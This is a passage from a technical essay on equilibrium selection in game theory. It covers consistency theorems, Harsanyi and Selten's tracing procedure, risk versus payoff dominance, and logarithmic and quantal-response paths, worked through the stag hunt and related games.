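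If the gamekeeper commits to staying at home, only the ordinary stag hunt remains, and consistency requires (Stag, Stag) to be in its solution. But if the gamekeeper protects stags in the same way, the only equilibrium is for both hunters to hunt hare, so consistency also requires (Hare, Hare) to be in the solution of the same stag hunt. A rule that selects only one of these equilibria must break one of the three requirements.

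Norde and colleagues proved the result for finite games with mixed strategies and also for games with compact, convex strategy sets and continuous, concave payoffs. The quadratic game belongs to the second class, so its concavity does not exempt it from the theorem.

A selection theorist should give up consistency. Without non-emptiness, the theory may select nothing, and without one-person rationality it may select a worse option for someone when nobody else is involved. Consistency is easier to doubt, because it treats a gamekeeper who could patrol but does not as equivalent to no gamekeeper at all. In the larger game, the possibility of a patrol gives the hunters a reason to expect each other to hunt stag. That reason is gone once the gamekeeper has committed to staying at home, even though the hunters' payoffs from each choice are unchanged.

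Even so, a selection rule may pick a different equilibrium for the hunters when a third player merely commits to the action that player would have taken anyway. This is hard to accept for anyone who thinks rational play should depend only on the actions and payoffs still open to the remaining players.

### Other routes to the same result

The theorem's predecessor, in *The Consistency Principle for Games in Strategic Form* (Peleg and Tijs, 1992), characterised Nash equilibrium by consistency, one-person rationality and the converse requirement that a profile which solves every smaller game must also solve the whole game. More recent theorems keep the players fixed and vary something else.

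Brandl and Brandt (2023), in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, vary the payoffs and prove that Nash equilibrium is the only solution concept that always gives an answer and has three properties. First, players give positive probability to any action that is strictly better than all their others whatever the opponents do. Second, duplicating an action makes no real difference. Third, if a profile is a solution of two games with the same actions, it is also a solution of the game in which players choose their actions before a coin toss decides which of the two they are playing.

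Every refinement violates at least one of these properties. Trembling-hand perfection fails the coin-toss property, as Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2025) note in *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games*. Suppose the entrant can open a large shop or a small one, and staying out is best if the store will fight. In one town, the store gets 1 more from fighting a large shop than from not fighting, and 3 less from fighting a small one. In another town, it gets 3 less from fighting a large shop and 1 more from fighting a small one. (Stay out, Fight) is perfect in each town, because the store may think that an entrant who comes in by mistake is much more likely to open the shop it gains from fighting. If a coin toss decides which town it is, the store gets 1 less on average from fighting either shop. Fighting is then weakly dominated, so the equilibrium is no longer perfect.

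That counts against perfection, but it arises because the store can hold different beliefs about mistakes in the two towns. Brandl and Brandt's result also depends on players choosing independently. According to *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026), correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium satisfy the same properties when solutions can be correlated.

Crescenzi (2026), in *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium*, varies the available actions and uses four axioms, two of which are enough to force every Nash equilibrium into the solution. *Joint dominance* requires the solution to include any profile in which each player's strategy is best whatever the others do. *Merging consistency* requires that any profile that solves two games also solve the combined game, in which each player has the actions available to them in either one.

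Suppose one hunter can choose either animal but the other can hunt only hare. Hare is then the best choice for the first hunter, so joint dominance makes (Hare, Hare) a solution. The same holds with the roles reversed. Merging the two games gives the full stag hunt, so (Hare, Hare) must be a solution of that game. By the same argument, (Stag, Stag) must also be a solution.

However, one hunter knows what the other will do in each of the smaller games, while neither knows in the merged game. This uncertainty is what makes the stag hunt difficult. Merging consistency does not account for it, so a selection theorist has good reason to reject that axiom as well. Crescenzi also points out that the theorem need not apply to a class of games in which every strategy set is convex, because the proof uses games in which a player has just two strategies.

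### Axioms for a refinement

In *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, Govindan and Wilson (2025) start from axioms that a refinement can satisfy. A solution is again a connected set of equilibria. It must contain an equilibrium that is credible at every stage of the game, even allowing for small mistakes by the other players. Adding dominated strategies or players that are irrelevant to the original players' decisions must not change the solution. The gamekeeper is not irrelevant, because a patrol changes which animal a hunter prefers, so the axioms avoid the conflict with consistency.

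They prove that, in sequential games without exceptional payoffs, any solution concept that satisfies these axioms must choose among the outcomes that are stable in Mertens's sense.

An example that van Damme takes from Kohlberg and Mertens shows how credibility and invariance together can produce forward induction. It starts from the battle of the sexes with an outside option and adds a third action for player 1 within the battle itself: taking the outside option with probability 3/4 and otherwise going to the opera. Player 1 could already have chosen this mixture at the start, so by invariance the addition should not change the solution. But the mixture yields player 1 2.25 if player 2 goes to the opera and 1.5 if player 2 goes to the football, while going to the football yields 0 and 1. Football is now strictly dominated for player 1 within the battle. Player 2 must therefore expect opera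 or the mixture, and goes to the opera in either case. Backward reasoning then gives (3, 1), without player 2 having to interpret player 1's earlier move.

This is a better foundation for stability than a list of examples in which it gives the right answer. But Govindan and Wilson do not cover games with exceptional payoffs, and they call checking stability in applications "a forbidding task", because it involves the equilibria of every nearby game with trembles. The axioms also do not require a single outcome, since stability satisfies all of them and keeps all three equilibria of the stag hunt.

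## How do Harsanyi and Selten choose one equilibrium?

Refinements do not eliminate either strict equilibrium of the stag hunt. Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory compares the remaining equilibria until only one is left. In the stag hunt, one of its two main criteria selects stag because its payoff is higher, and the other selects hare because it is safer. The 1988 theory gave priority to the payoff criterion, but Harsanyi later dropped that criterion.

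### What the theory assumes

Van Damme traces the theory to three postulates. First, a theory of rational play should recommend exactly one strategy profile in each game. Second, the profile should be self-enforcing, meaning that no player who expects the others to follow it gains by deviating. Third, the theory should apply to every game and give the same answer wherever that game arises. Harsanyi and Selten call this last idea the assumption of endogenous expectations. Players must form their expectations from the game's mathematical structure alone, not from history, custom or the names of the actions.

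Norde and colleagues proved that a theory that always selects one equilibrium must violate consistency. Harsanyi and Selten keep a weaker requirement, that a self-contained part of the game should have the same solution as it would if it were the whole game.

### The cost of symmetry

In the battle of the sexes, swapping the two players and the two events gives back the same game. Any reason based on the game's structure for choosing the opera is therefore equally a reason for choosing the football. A theory that uses only this structure must choose the mixed equilibrium, which gives each player only 3/4. Both players would do better if they followed an arbitrary custom about which event to attend.

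The loss can carry over to larger games. When player 1 can take 2 instead of playing the battle of the sexes, forward induction leads to (3, 1). In Harsanyi and Selten's theory, the battle is worth 3/4 to player 1 whatever came before it, so player 1 takes the 2 and the outcome is (2, 0), which is worse for both players than (3, 1). If player 1 turned down the 2 anyway, player 2 would have to conclude that this was a mistake.

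### The procedure

Harsanyi and Selten first add mistakes to the game. They split a player who moves at several points into several agents with the same payoffs, and each agent takes each available action by mistake with the same small probability ε. They then solve this game and let ε go to zero, relying on an unpublished paper of their own to show that a limit exists. This step removes empty threats such as the chain store's.

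They then break the game into parts. A group of agents is a cell if outsiders can only rescale the group's payoffs or add constants to them, which never changes what a member should do. The battle of the sexes after the outside option is a cell. They solve the smallest cells first, fix the strategies they find there, and move on to the rest of the game.

The third step simplifies each part. An action is inferior if the same agent has another action that is a best reply to all the same beliefs and to some others. Harsanyi and Selten delete inferior actions and replace duplicates with an equal mixture of them. If this creates new cells, they go back and solve those first.

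Next, they list the candidates. A formation is a set of actions for each agent that contains all of that agent's best replies whenever it believes the others will play only actions in their own sets. Harsanyi and Selten take one candidate from each formation that contains no smaller one. A strict equilibrium is a formation by itself, so the candidates in the stag hunt are (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare). The mixed equilibrium is not a candidate, because the only formation that contains it also contains the two smaller ones.

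The theory then compares the candidates in pairs and keeps those that the others dominate least, repeating the comparison until no more drop out. If one candidate remains, it is the solution. If several tie, the theory replaces them with the single equilibrium that players would reach if they began by thinking each of the tied candidates equally likely. It then compares this equilibrium with the candidates that dropped out in the last round.

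### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. In the stag hunt, (Stag, Stag) payoff-dominates (Hare, Hare), because it gives each hunter 4 instead of 2. In the battle of the sexes, neither pure equilibrium payoff-dominates the other.

Risk dominance concerns players who believe that one of two equilibria is the solution but do not know which. One equilibrium risk-dominates the other if these players would eventually settle on it because the other is too risky. When two players have two actions each and both equilibria are strict, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone.

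A hunter who alone deviates from (Stag, Stag) gets 3 instead of 4, so the product of the two hunters' losses is 1 × 1 = 1. A hunter who alone deviates from (Hare, Hare) gets 0 instead of 2, so the product is 2 × 2 = 4. (Hare, Hare) risk-dominates (Stag, Stag) because its product is larger.

Harsanyi and Selten derive this test from four axioms:

1. In every game, either one equilibrium dominates the other or neither does, and never both.
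2. If the game is symmetric and the players disagree about which equilibrium is better, neither dominates.
3. Two games with the same best replies have the same dominance relation.
4. If an equilibrium dominates or ties, and we raise one player's payoff there while leaving all other payoffs alone, it then dominates.

To see why these axioms lead to the product of losses, let q₁ be the probability of player 2's choosing the first equilibrium's action at which player 1 is indifferent between the two actions, and define q₂ in the same way for player 2. By the third axiom, only q₁ and q₂ matter. In the battle of the sexes, these thresholds for the opera are 1/4 and 3/4, which add up to 1, and the second axiom makes that game a tie. Any other game whose thresholds add up to 1 has the same best replies as some symmetric game of this kind, so it is a tie too. If we then raise player 1's payoff at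 the first equilibrium, q₁ falls, and by the fourth axiom the first equilibrium now dominates. The first equilibrium therefore risk-dominates the second exactly when

q₁ + q₂ < 1,

which rearranges to the statement that its product of losses is larger. For stag, both thresholds are 2/3 and their sum is 4/3, so stag loses.

We can also picture the test as a comparison of areas in a unit square, where each axis shows the probability that one hunter assigns to the other hunting stag. Both should hunt stag if their beliefs fall in one corner, of area 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and hare if they fall in the opposite corner, of area 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

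The product resembles Nash's bargaining solution. In a passage that Kuhn and colleagues reproduce, Harsanyi and Selten say that they wanted risk dominance to give Nash's result and that this was not "an unintended by-product". If two players must name the same division of one unit to get anything, a player who deviates loses their whole share. The product of the losses is therefore the product of the shares, which is largest when each player gets half. Changing the units of one player's payoffs multiplies both products by the same number, so the comparison avoids the problem with units that equal multipliers have in games with shared constraints.

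### Where the players' first beliefs come from

For larger games, where comparing products of losses is not enough, Harsanyi and Selten define risk dominance through a two-stage process. Players first form rough expectations, then adjust them until they are consistent.

Suppose the two equilibria are s and s′. Each player first assumes that the others all know which one is the solution. The player gives probability z to s and 1 − z to s′, and chooses a best reply. The others do not know this player's z, so they treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability they attach to an action is the share of values of z for which that action is the best reply. These probabilities, one set for each player, are the prior.

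In the stag hunt, stag is the best reply only when z is above 2/3, so under the prior each hunter hunts stag with probability 1/3.

The uniform distribution of z is a convention, which Harsanyi and Selten justify by the principle of insufficient reason, because nothing in the game makes one value more likely than another. The scheme also assumes that a player expects all the opponents to follow the same equilibrium. Werner Güth objected in 1985 that this can misrepresent the strategic situation, and suggested treating the opponents' choices as independent. The two versions are equivalent when there is only one opponent.

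### The linear tracing procedure

If both hunters simply replied to the prior, they would have plans but not necessarily an equilibrium. The tracing procedure links the two with a series of games, one for each t between 0 and 1. In game t, a player who uses strategy sᵢ gets

(1 − t) uᵢ(sᵢ, p₋ᵢ) + t uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

where p₋ᵢ is the prior about the others and s₋ᵢ is what they actually do. At t = 0, each player replies to the prior and ignores the others' plans. At t = 1, the players are in the original game. The linear tracing procedure starts from the equilibrium at t = 0 and follows a continuous path of equilibria to t = 1. We can think of t as the players' confidence in the solution that is emerging.

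In the stag hunt, a hunter at t = 0 expects 4 × 1/3 = 4/3 from stag and 2 + 1/3 = 7/3 from hare, so both hunters choose hare. The table shows one hunter's payoffs as t increases while the other continues to plan on hare.

| t | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |

Hare is better by 1 + t throughout, so neither hunter ever wants to change, and the path ends at (Hare, Hare). This agrees with the comparison of products.

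From t = 1/2 onwards, the game has two more equilibria, one in which both hunt stag and one that is mixed. As we follow them backwards from t = 1, they move towards each other and merge at t = 1/2. They form a separate curve that never touches the path from the prior, so the hunters have no continuous route to the stag equilibrium.

With other priors, players may have to change their plans along the way. Suppose the first hunter starts out certain that the second will hunt stag, while the second gives the first only a 40 per cent chance of doing so. The first then plans on stag and the second on hare. As t rises, each gives more weight to what the other is actually planning. The first hunter would switch to hare at t = 1/3, before the second would switch to stag at t = 4/9, so both end up hunting hare. If the second hunter starts at 60 per cent instead, the switch to stag comes at t = 1/6,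 before the first hunter would change plans, and both end up hunting stag.

If the figure is exactly 50 per cent, both want to change at t = 1/3 and the path splits into three, one branch for each equilibrium of the stag hunt. Such splits are exceptional, because the linear procedure gives a single answer for almost all priors. Harsanyi's logarithmic tracing procedure, which adds a small term that keeps every action's probability positive, covers the remaining cases and here leads to the mixed equilibrium. (*Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (2026) studies a related method.)

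### What happens in a tie

The same method produces the mixed equilibrium of the battle of the sexes. The products of losses are 3 × 1 for the opera and 1 × 3 for the football, so the two candidates tie and a substitute is needed. The search for it starts from the belief that each player is equally likely to choose either event, and both players plan to attend their own favourite. At t = 1/2, both become willing to switch. If only one switched, two identical positions would be treated differently, so both must start to mix. The probability that each chooses their own favourite then falls from 1 at t = 1/2 to 3/4 at t = 1.

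Harsanyi and Selten's theory can select an equilibrium that it has already eliminated as worse for both players. This happens in the quadratic game with a = b = 2 when each player can choose only −1, 0 or 1, a restriction we impose because the theory is for finite games. The three equilibria (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) are all strict, and all become candidates. The theory eliminates (0, 0) because the other two payoff-dominate it, and those two then tie by symmetry. A player who thinks −1 and 1 equally likely does best by choosing 0, and tracing from that belief leads directly to (0, 0).

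A theory that ignores the names of actions could hardly give a different result. But two people playing this game would have good reason to adopt any convention, such as "choose the positive number".

### Stag or hare?

The 1988 theory applies payoff dominance before risk dominance, so it selects (Stag, Stag). Harsanyi and Selten argue that rational players should be able to rely on one another's collective rationality. If both equilibria are self-enforcing and one is better for everybody, they expect the players to choose that one.

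Harsanyi and Selten were not entirely comfortable relying on payoff dominance. In the postscript to their book, they discuss Aumann's argument that talking beforehand does not help the hunters. They conclude that players cannot be expected to achieve payoff dominance unless it is part of their idea of rationality "from the very beginning". This answer is candid, but it assumes payoff dominance instead of justifying it.

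Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, raise the same objection with a bet. You win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, but lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Accepting is an equilibrium, and you are both better off if you both accept than if you both decline. But accepting is worthwhile only if you are at least 90 per cent sure that the stranger will accept, and van Damme and Carlsson believe that many people would hesitate even if they could talk first. The product of losses is 81 times as large for the equilibrium in which both decline.

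Payoff dominance can also depend on payoffs that neither player can influence. Suppose each hunter loses 3 whenever the *other* hunts stag. The game becomes:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Hare** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The loss is the same whichever animal a hunter chooses, so it does not affect how stag compares with hare, whatever the hunter believes the other will do. The best replies and the risk-dominant equilibrium are therefore unchanged. But (Hare, Hare) now has the higher payoffs, so the 1988 theory selects hare instead of stag. A defender of payoff dominance can reply that the hunters should think as a team, and that a team would care about losses its members impose on one another. This view of rationality is coherent, but it goes well beyond best replies, which are all that the other parts of the theory use.

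The criterion also does not guarantee an outcome that is good for everyone. In an example from van Damme, player 3 can end the game with 1 for each player, or let players 1 and 2 each choose one of two actions. If both choose the first action, all three players get 2. If both choose the second, players 1 and 2 get 3 each and player 3 gets nothing. If they mismatch, nobody gets anything. The game between players 1 and 2 is a cell, in which the second equilibrium payoff-dominates the first. Player 3 foresees this and ends the game, so everyone gets 1, even though there is an equilibrium in which everyone gets 2.

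### Harsanyi's 1995 theory

Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy. He uses these measures to estimate a theoretical probability that each equilibrium will emerge. If one equilibrium has a higher probability than all the others, it is the solution.

Harsanyi's new theory does not use payoff dominance. It also replaces comparisons between pairs of equilibria with a single comparison of all of them, which identifies the least risky one. In the stag hunt, it selects (Hare, Hare), whereas his earlier theory with Selten selected (Stag, Stag).

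I don't think this shows that hunting hare is the rational choice, because under either theory stag is still the best reply for a hunter who is 70 per cent sure that the other will hunt stag. Harsanyi changed his view of what players should believe when they have only the payoffs to go on.

### Cycles and resistance dominance

Harsanyi and Selten knew that comparing equilibria in pairs has a drawback, because risk dominance can form a cycle in which one equilibrium dominates a second, the second dominates a third, and the third dominates the first. In the following game, each player gets 3 if their choices match, and one of the two gets 1 if they do not.

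| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| **C** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 3, 3 |

The test for two actions can be used to compare (A, A) with (B, B), because C is never a best reply to a mixture of A and B. A player loses 3 by moving alone from (A, A) to B, but only 2 by moving alone from (B, B) to A. The products of the two players' losses are 9 and 4, so A risk-dominates B. By the same calculation, B risk-dominates C and C risk-dominates A.

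Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory still selects an equilibrium. It treats the three equilibria as tied and uses a substitute, which by symmetry must be the equilibrium in which both players choose each action with probability 1/3. Each player then expects a payoff of 4/3, instead of the 3 they would get in any of the tied equilibria.

In their 1989 book, *Unique solutions for strategic games*, Werner Güth and B. Kalkofen proposed a way to avoid cycles that starts from each player's resistance. Suppose the players are at equilibrium s, and each opponent independently switches to their action in another equilibrium, s′, with probability z. A player's resistance at s against s′ is the largest z at which they still prefer their own action in s to their action in s′. In the stag hunt, a hunter's resistance is 1/3 at stag against hare and 2/3 at hare against stag.

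For each equilibrium, Güth and Kalkofen list the resistance of every other equilibrium against it, from largest to smallest. They select the equilibrium whose largest entry is lowest, and use the later entries to break ties. The resistance against hare is 1/3 and the resistance against stag is 2/3, so the rule selects hare. Because the rule ranks equilibria by their lists, it cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

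In the game with three actions, every equilibrium faces resistances of 3/5 and 2/5, so the rule correctly finds a tie. If we raise both payoffs at (A, A) from 3 to 3.1, the pairwise risk comparisons still form a cycle. But the strongest resistance against A is now about 0.59, lower than the 0.61 against B and 0.60 against C, so the rule selects A.

The theory does not specify how to combine players' resistances into one number when they differ at the same equilibrium, and van Damme reports that different ways of combining them can lead to different solutions. In 1995, Selten proposed axioms that determine how to combine them for a restricted class of games. Resistance dominance and risk dominance agree with two hunters, but van Damme and Carlsson show that they generally differ with more than two.

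### Duplicated actions

The 1988 procedure starts with uniform mistakes, so its answer depends on how a modeller lists the actions. In the earlier game, player 1 can either collect 2 or play a version of matching pennies that pays at most 1. Suppose player 1 makes a single choice between collecting the 2, heads and tails. Player 1 collects the 2, so player 2's plan matters only if player 1 makes a mistake. Heads and tails are equally likely mistakes. But if the modeller lists heads twice, once for each hand that could turn the coin, heads becomes twice as likely as tails and player 2 should prepare for heads. If the modeller lists tails twice instead, player 2 should prepare for tails.

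The procedure merges duplicate actions only after it has added the mistakes. Merging them first would deal with exact copies, but not with two actions whose payoffs differ by a trivial amount, because these would not be merged and each would still add its own mistakes.

An action that is dominated in the original game may also stop being dominated once players make mistakes, and the solution can then include it. Van Damme (1990), in *On Dominance Solvable Games and Equilibrium Selection Theories*, shows that even when repeatedly deleting dominated actions leaves a single equilibrium, Harsanyi and Selten's solution may be a different one. This is a more serious problem than the dependence on duplicates, because deleting dominated actions is among the least controversial steps in game theory.

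### Jumps

A small change in payoffs can change the solution abruptly. In the battle of the sexes, if the row player's payoff from going to the opera together rises from 3 to 3.01, the products of losses become 3.01 for the opera and 3 for the football, so the theory selects the opera. The row player's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 3.01 and the column player's from 0.75 to 1. If the payoff falls to 2.99 instead, the theory selects the football. A slight asymmetry therefore removes the loss caused by symmetry, provided that both players know the payoffs precisely enough to see which equilibrium it favors.

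As long as both pure equilibria of such a game remain strict, its equilibria stay apart from one another as payoffs change. A rule that selects one of them in some games and another in others must therefore jump between them somewhere. Critics can fairly object only to where the jumps occur.

In many applications the theory's answers are sensible. When firms with different costs decide simultaneously whether to enter a market, many equilibria can exist, each with a different set of entrants. The theory selects the one in which the lowest-cost firms enter, until another entrant would lose money. When a seller who places no value on an object faces one buyer who values it at 1, the price is 0.5, and with two such buyers it rises to 0.6. When two players divide a dollar and one of them has an outside option worth α, that player gets the larger of √α and 1/2. An option worth 0.16 makes no difference,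 while one worth 0.36 raises the player's share to 0.6.

Other results are harder to explain. Güth and Selten applied the theory to the sale of a work of art that may be a forgery, where the seller knows whether it is genuine and the buyer does not. At some parameter values the price jumps, and van Damme reports that Güth and Selten had no plausible intuitive explanation for it. In a model of education as a signal of ability, Güth and van Damme found a jump at the point where a different step of the procedure begins to determine which equilibrium is selected. This kind of jump reflects the order in which Harsanyi and Selten arranged their criteria, and players would have little reason to anticipate it unless they already accepted the theory.

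### Can players find the solution?

Nash's argument requires that players can deduce the prediction. In *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (2010), Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani prove that finding the equilibrium at the end of the linear tracing path is PSPACE-complete, even with two players. It is therefore as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the problem's size and no limit on time.

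Finding *some* Nash equilibrium is probably easier. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed profile is an equilibrium, but there is no obvious quick way to check that it lies at the end of the right path. Along the path, t may also fall for a while before it rises again, which fits poorly with the idea that players steadily gain confidence in a solution.

The result concerns the hardest cases, and small games are manageable. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses a slightly modified version of the procedure as a benchmark and obtains a single equilibrium for each of 1,487 games. Where a game had several symmetric equilibria, the procedure selected a payoff-dominant one in 328 cases and a risk-dominant one in 1,026. Payoff dominance, the criterion Harsanyi and Selten doubted most, therefore decided fewer than a quarter of these games.

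## Does adding a strictly concave term to the payoffs choose an equilibrium?

Regularisation adds a strictly concave function of a player's own probabilities to the payoff in a finite game. Every player then has a single best reply, but the game can still have several equilibria. This happens in the stag hunt when a small multiple of q² is subtracted from each player's payoff, where q is the player's probability of choosing one of the two actions. However, if the weight on the original payoffs starts at zero and grows, the equilibria form a path that can be followed from a known starting point to an equilibrium of the original game.

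### A logarithmic term

Suppose player i uses action j with probability xᵢⱼ and maximises

λuᵢ + Σⱼ log xᵢⱼ,

where uᵢ is the expected payoff in the original game and λ is the weight on it. The logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, so each player's single best reply gives every action some probability.

Take a game in which two players get 1 each if they choose the same one of two actions, and nothing otherwise. Player 1 chooses the first action with probability x and player 2 with probability y. Player 1 maximises

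λ[xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)] + log x + log(1 − x).

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

λ(2y − 1) = (2x − 1)/(x(1 − x)),

and player 2's condition is the same with x and y exchanged. The right-hand side increases with x. If x were larger than y, player 1's condition would have the larger right-hand side and player 2's the larger left-hand side, which is impossible. So x = y in every equilibrium, and either x is 1/2 or

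x(1 − x) = 1/λ.

Since x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, the only equilibrium for λ up to 4 is (1/2, 1/2). Above 4 there are two more. At λ = 6.25, x(1 − x) must be 0.16 in these two, so both players choose the first action with probability 0.2 in one and 0.8 in the other. At λ = 100, the probabilities in the three equilibria are about 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99, close to those in the three equilibria of the original game.

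The threshold of 4 comes from the slope of the best reply. At (1/2, 1/2), the second derivative of player 1's objective is −8 and the first derivative changes with y at the rate 2λ, so the slope is λ/4, which exceeds 1 when λ is above 4. The objective is strictly concave at every λ, but above 4 the interaction term is larger than the curvature, as in the quadratic game with a = b = 2.

### The path from λ = 0

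At λ = 0 the players do not affect one another, and each maximises the sum of logarithms by giving every action the same probability. For small λ the best-reply map is a contraction, so there is only one equilibrium. The selection rule follows the connected set of equilibria that starts at λ = 0 and ignores any separate ones that appear at larger λ. With m actions, a player at an equilibrium on this path could gain at most (m − 1)/λ by deviating in the original game. This bound goes to zero as λ grows, so the path can lead only to a Nash equilibrium of that game.

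In the matching game, the path splits into three at λ = 4 and does not select an equilibrium. A small difference in payoffs prevents this. If the payoff for matching on the first action is 1.1 instead of 1, the path bends towards that action and gives it probability 0.83 at λ = 6.25. Two other equilibria exist by then, but they lie on a separate curve.

In the stag hunt, the probability p of hunting stag satisfies

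λ(3p − 2) = (2p − 1)/(p(1 − p)).

Against a hunter who is equally likely to choose either animal, stag has a payoff 1/2 lower than hare, so p starts to fall as λ increases. At λ = 1, p is 0.41, at λ = 5 it is 0.10, and the path ends with both hunting hare. The equilibrium near (Stag, Stag) appears only when λ reaches about 9.4, and it too lies on a separate curve.

A different starting point can reverse this result. Replacing the two logarithms with 1.8 log p + 0.2 log(1 − p), which is also strictly concave, makes each hunter hunt stag with probability 0.9 at λ = 0, and the path then leads to (Stag, Stag). Any starting probability above 2/3 has the same effect, because stag is then the best reply to the starting point.

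The quadratic game with a = b = 2 is even more sensitive. Suppose we subtract κ(x − 0.1)²/2 from player 1's payoff and κ(y − 0.1)²/2 from player 2's, then lower κ from a very high value to zero. Both players start near 0.1, and the path reaches (1, 1) when κ is about 1.1 and stays there. Replacing 0.1 with −0.1 in both terms makes the players start near −0.1, and the path ends at (−1, −1). The concave term makes the path possible, but the sign of the starting point determines which equilibrium it reaches, and the original payoffs give no basis for choosing between the two.

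### Harsanyi's logarithmic tracing procedure

Harsanyi used logarithms in a more limited role, to settle the cases in which the linear tracing path splits. In the version that van Damme sets out, player i's payoff in game t of the linear procedure gains the term

ε(1 − t) αᵢ Σ log sᵢ(a),

where the sum runs over i's actions and αᵢ is the largest difference that i's own choice can ever make to i's payoff. For each small ε, one follows the equilibrium from t = 0 to t = 1, and then lets ε go to zero.

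Harsanyi and Selten believed that this always works. In 1991 Schanuel and colleagues found two gaps in the argument: the continuation from t = 0 need not be a curve, and the end points need not approach a limit as ε shrinks. They repaired the argument by showing that, for all but finitely many values of ε, there is exactly one analytic curve from the starting equilibrium, and that the end points of these curves converge as ε shrinks. The result agrees with the linear procedure whenever that procedure gives a single answer.

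In Harsanyi's procedure, the prior almost always determines which equilibrium is selected, and the logarithmic terms matter only when the prior leaves a tie. The rule that starts from λ = 0 has no separate prior, and its logarithmic term determines the starting point and shapes the whole path. *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Method for Computing Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2025) extends the logarithmic procedure to games with sequential moves because smooth paths are easier for a computer to follow.

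### Quantal response paths

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, derived a similar path from a model of imperfect choice. Their players choose better actions more often, but not always, and expect the others to do the same. In the logit version, a player chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the action's expected payoff. These probabilities are the best reply of a player who maximises λ times the expected payoff plus the entropy of their own strategy, −Σ x log x, which is strictly concave.

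At λ = 0 the players again choose uniformly. McKelvey and Palfrey prove that, except for special payoffs, the path of equilibria starting there leads to a single Nash equilibrium as λ grows. In the matching game the slope of the logit reply at 1/2 is λ/2, so the threshold above which there are three equilibria is λ = 2 instead of λ = 4.

Logit also follows from assuming a penalty for precise choice, measured by entropy, but Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, call this penalty function "somewhat arbitrary". With entropy, the probability of an unprofitable action falls exponentially with λ times the loss. With the logarithmic term, it falls only in inverse proportion to that product, so players take much longer to become nearly certain of what they will do.

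### The square-root rule

For a class of coordination games, the logarithmic path has a simple formula. Yali Dong and Boyu Zhang derive it in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*. If all n players choose action j, player i gets aᵢⱼ, which is positive, and if they do not all choose the same action, everyone gets zero. For each action, define

Mⱼ = the highest value of t / [(1 + a₁ⱼt)(1 + a₂ⱼt)…(1 + aₙⱼt)] over t > 0.

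If one action has a lower Mⱼ than every other, the path leads to coordination on it.

To see why, let Uⱼ be λ times the probability that everyone chooses j. The first-order conditions imply that the fraction above, with Uⱼ in place of t, has the same value h for every action. As Uⱼ grows, its fraction rises from zero to a single peak, Mⱼ, and then falls back towards zero. The path starts at λ = 0, where every Uⱼ is zero, and h rises along it until it reaches the lowest peak. For the action with that peak, Uⱼ keeps growing, so h falls. The other actions have not reached their peaks, so their Uⱼ shrink as h falls, and their probabilities go to zero. In the matching game both peaks are 1/4, and the two actions reach them together at λ = 4, where the path splits.

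With two players, 1/Mⱼ equals (√a₁ⱼ + √a₂ⱼ)², so the path selects the action with the largest sum of square roots. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016) had already found this rule for two actions in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*. Their version also covers games with nonzero payoffs for a mismatch, if the players' losses from deviating alone replace the payoffs. In the stag hunt, the path selects hare, because the sum is √2 + √2 ≈ 2.83 for hare and 1 + 1 = 2 for stag.

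The square-root rule fails with three players. Suppose action A gives the players payoffs of 16, 1 and 1, and action B gives each player 4.41. The square roots add up to 6 for A and 6.3 for B, but M is about 0.03340 for A and 0.03359 for B, so the path leads to A.

In Dong and Zhang's games, if one action pays every player more than any other action does, it has the lowest index. The stag hunt is outside this class because a hunter who takes a hare alone still gets 3. In the stag hunt, the path leads to the equilibrium that is worse for both players. Dong and Zhang have no comparable formula for general coordination games or for the logit path.

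### Different rules, different equilibria

Suppose two players each get 4 if they coordinate on B. If they coordinate on A, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets 1. The table compares four rules for this game and for a second game in which player 1 gets 12 and player 2 gets 0.2 if they coordinate on A.

| Rule | A pays (10, 1) | A pays (12, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total payoff | A (11 against 8) | A (12.2 against 8) |
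| Logit path | A | A |
| Logarithmic path | A (4.16 against 4) | B (3.91 against 4) |
| Risk dominance | B (10 against 16) | B (2.4 against 16) |

Of the three rules with a simple formula, only total payoff picks A in the second game. The logit and logarithmic paths both start from equal probabilities but end at different equilibria. In that game, player 2 does better by choosing A only if player 1 is at least 95 per cent likely to choose it. Player 1 has more at stake and moves towards A at first, while player 2 moves towards B. On the logit path, player 1's probability of choosing A rises quickly and reaches 95 per cent when λ is about 0.75, and player 2 then turns towards A too. On the logarithmic path, that probability never rises above about 72 per cent before player 2's move towards B makes B the better choice for both.

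λ also reverses direction along the logarithmic path in this game. It rises to about 1.42, falls to about 1.40 and then rises without falling again. A selection rule of this kind therefore has to follow the connected path, even where λ falls.

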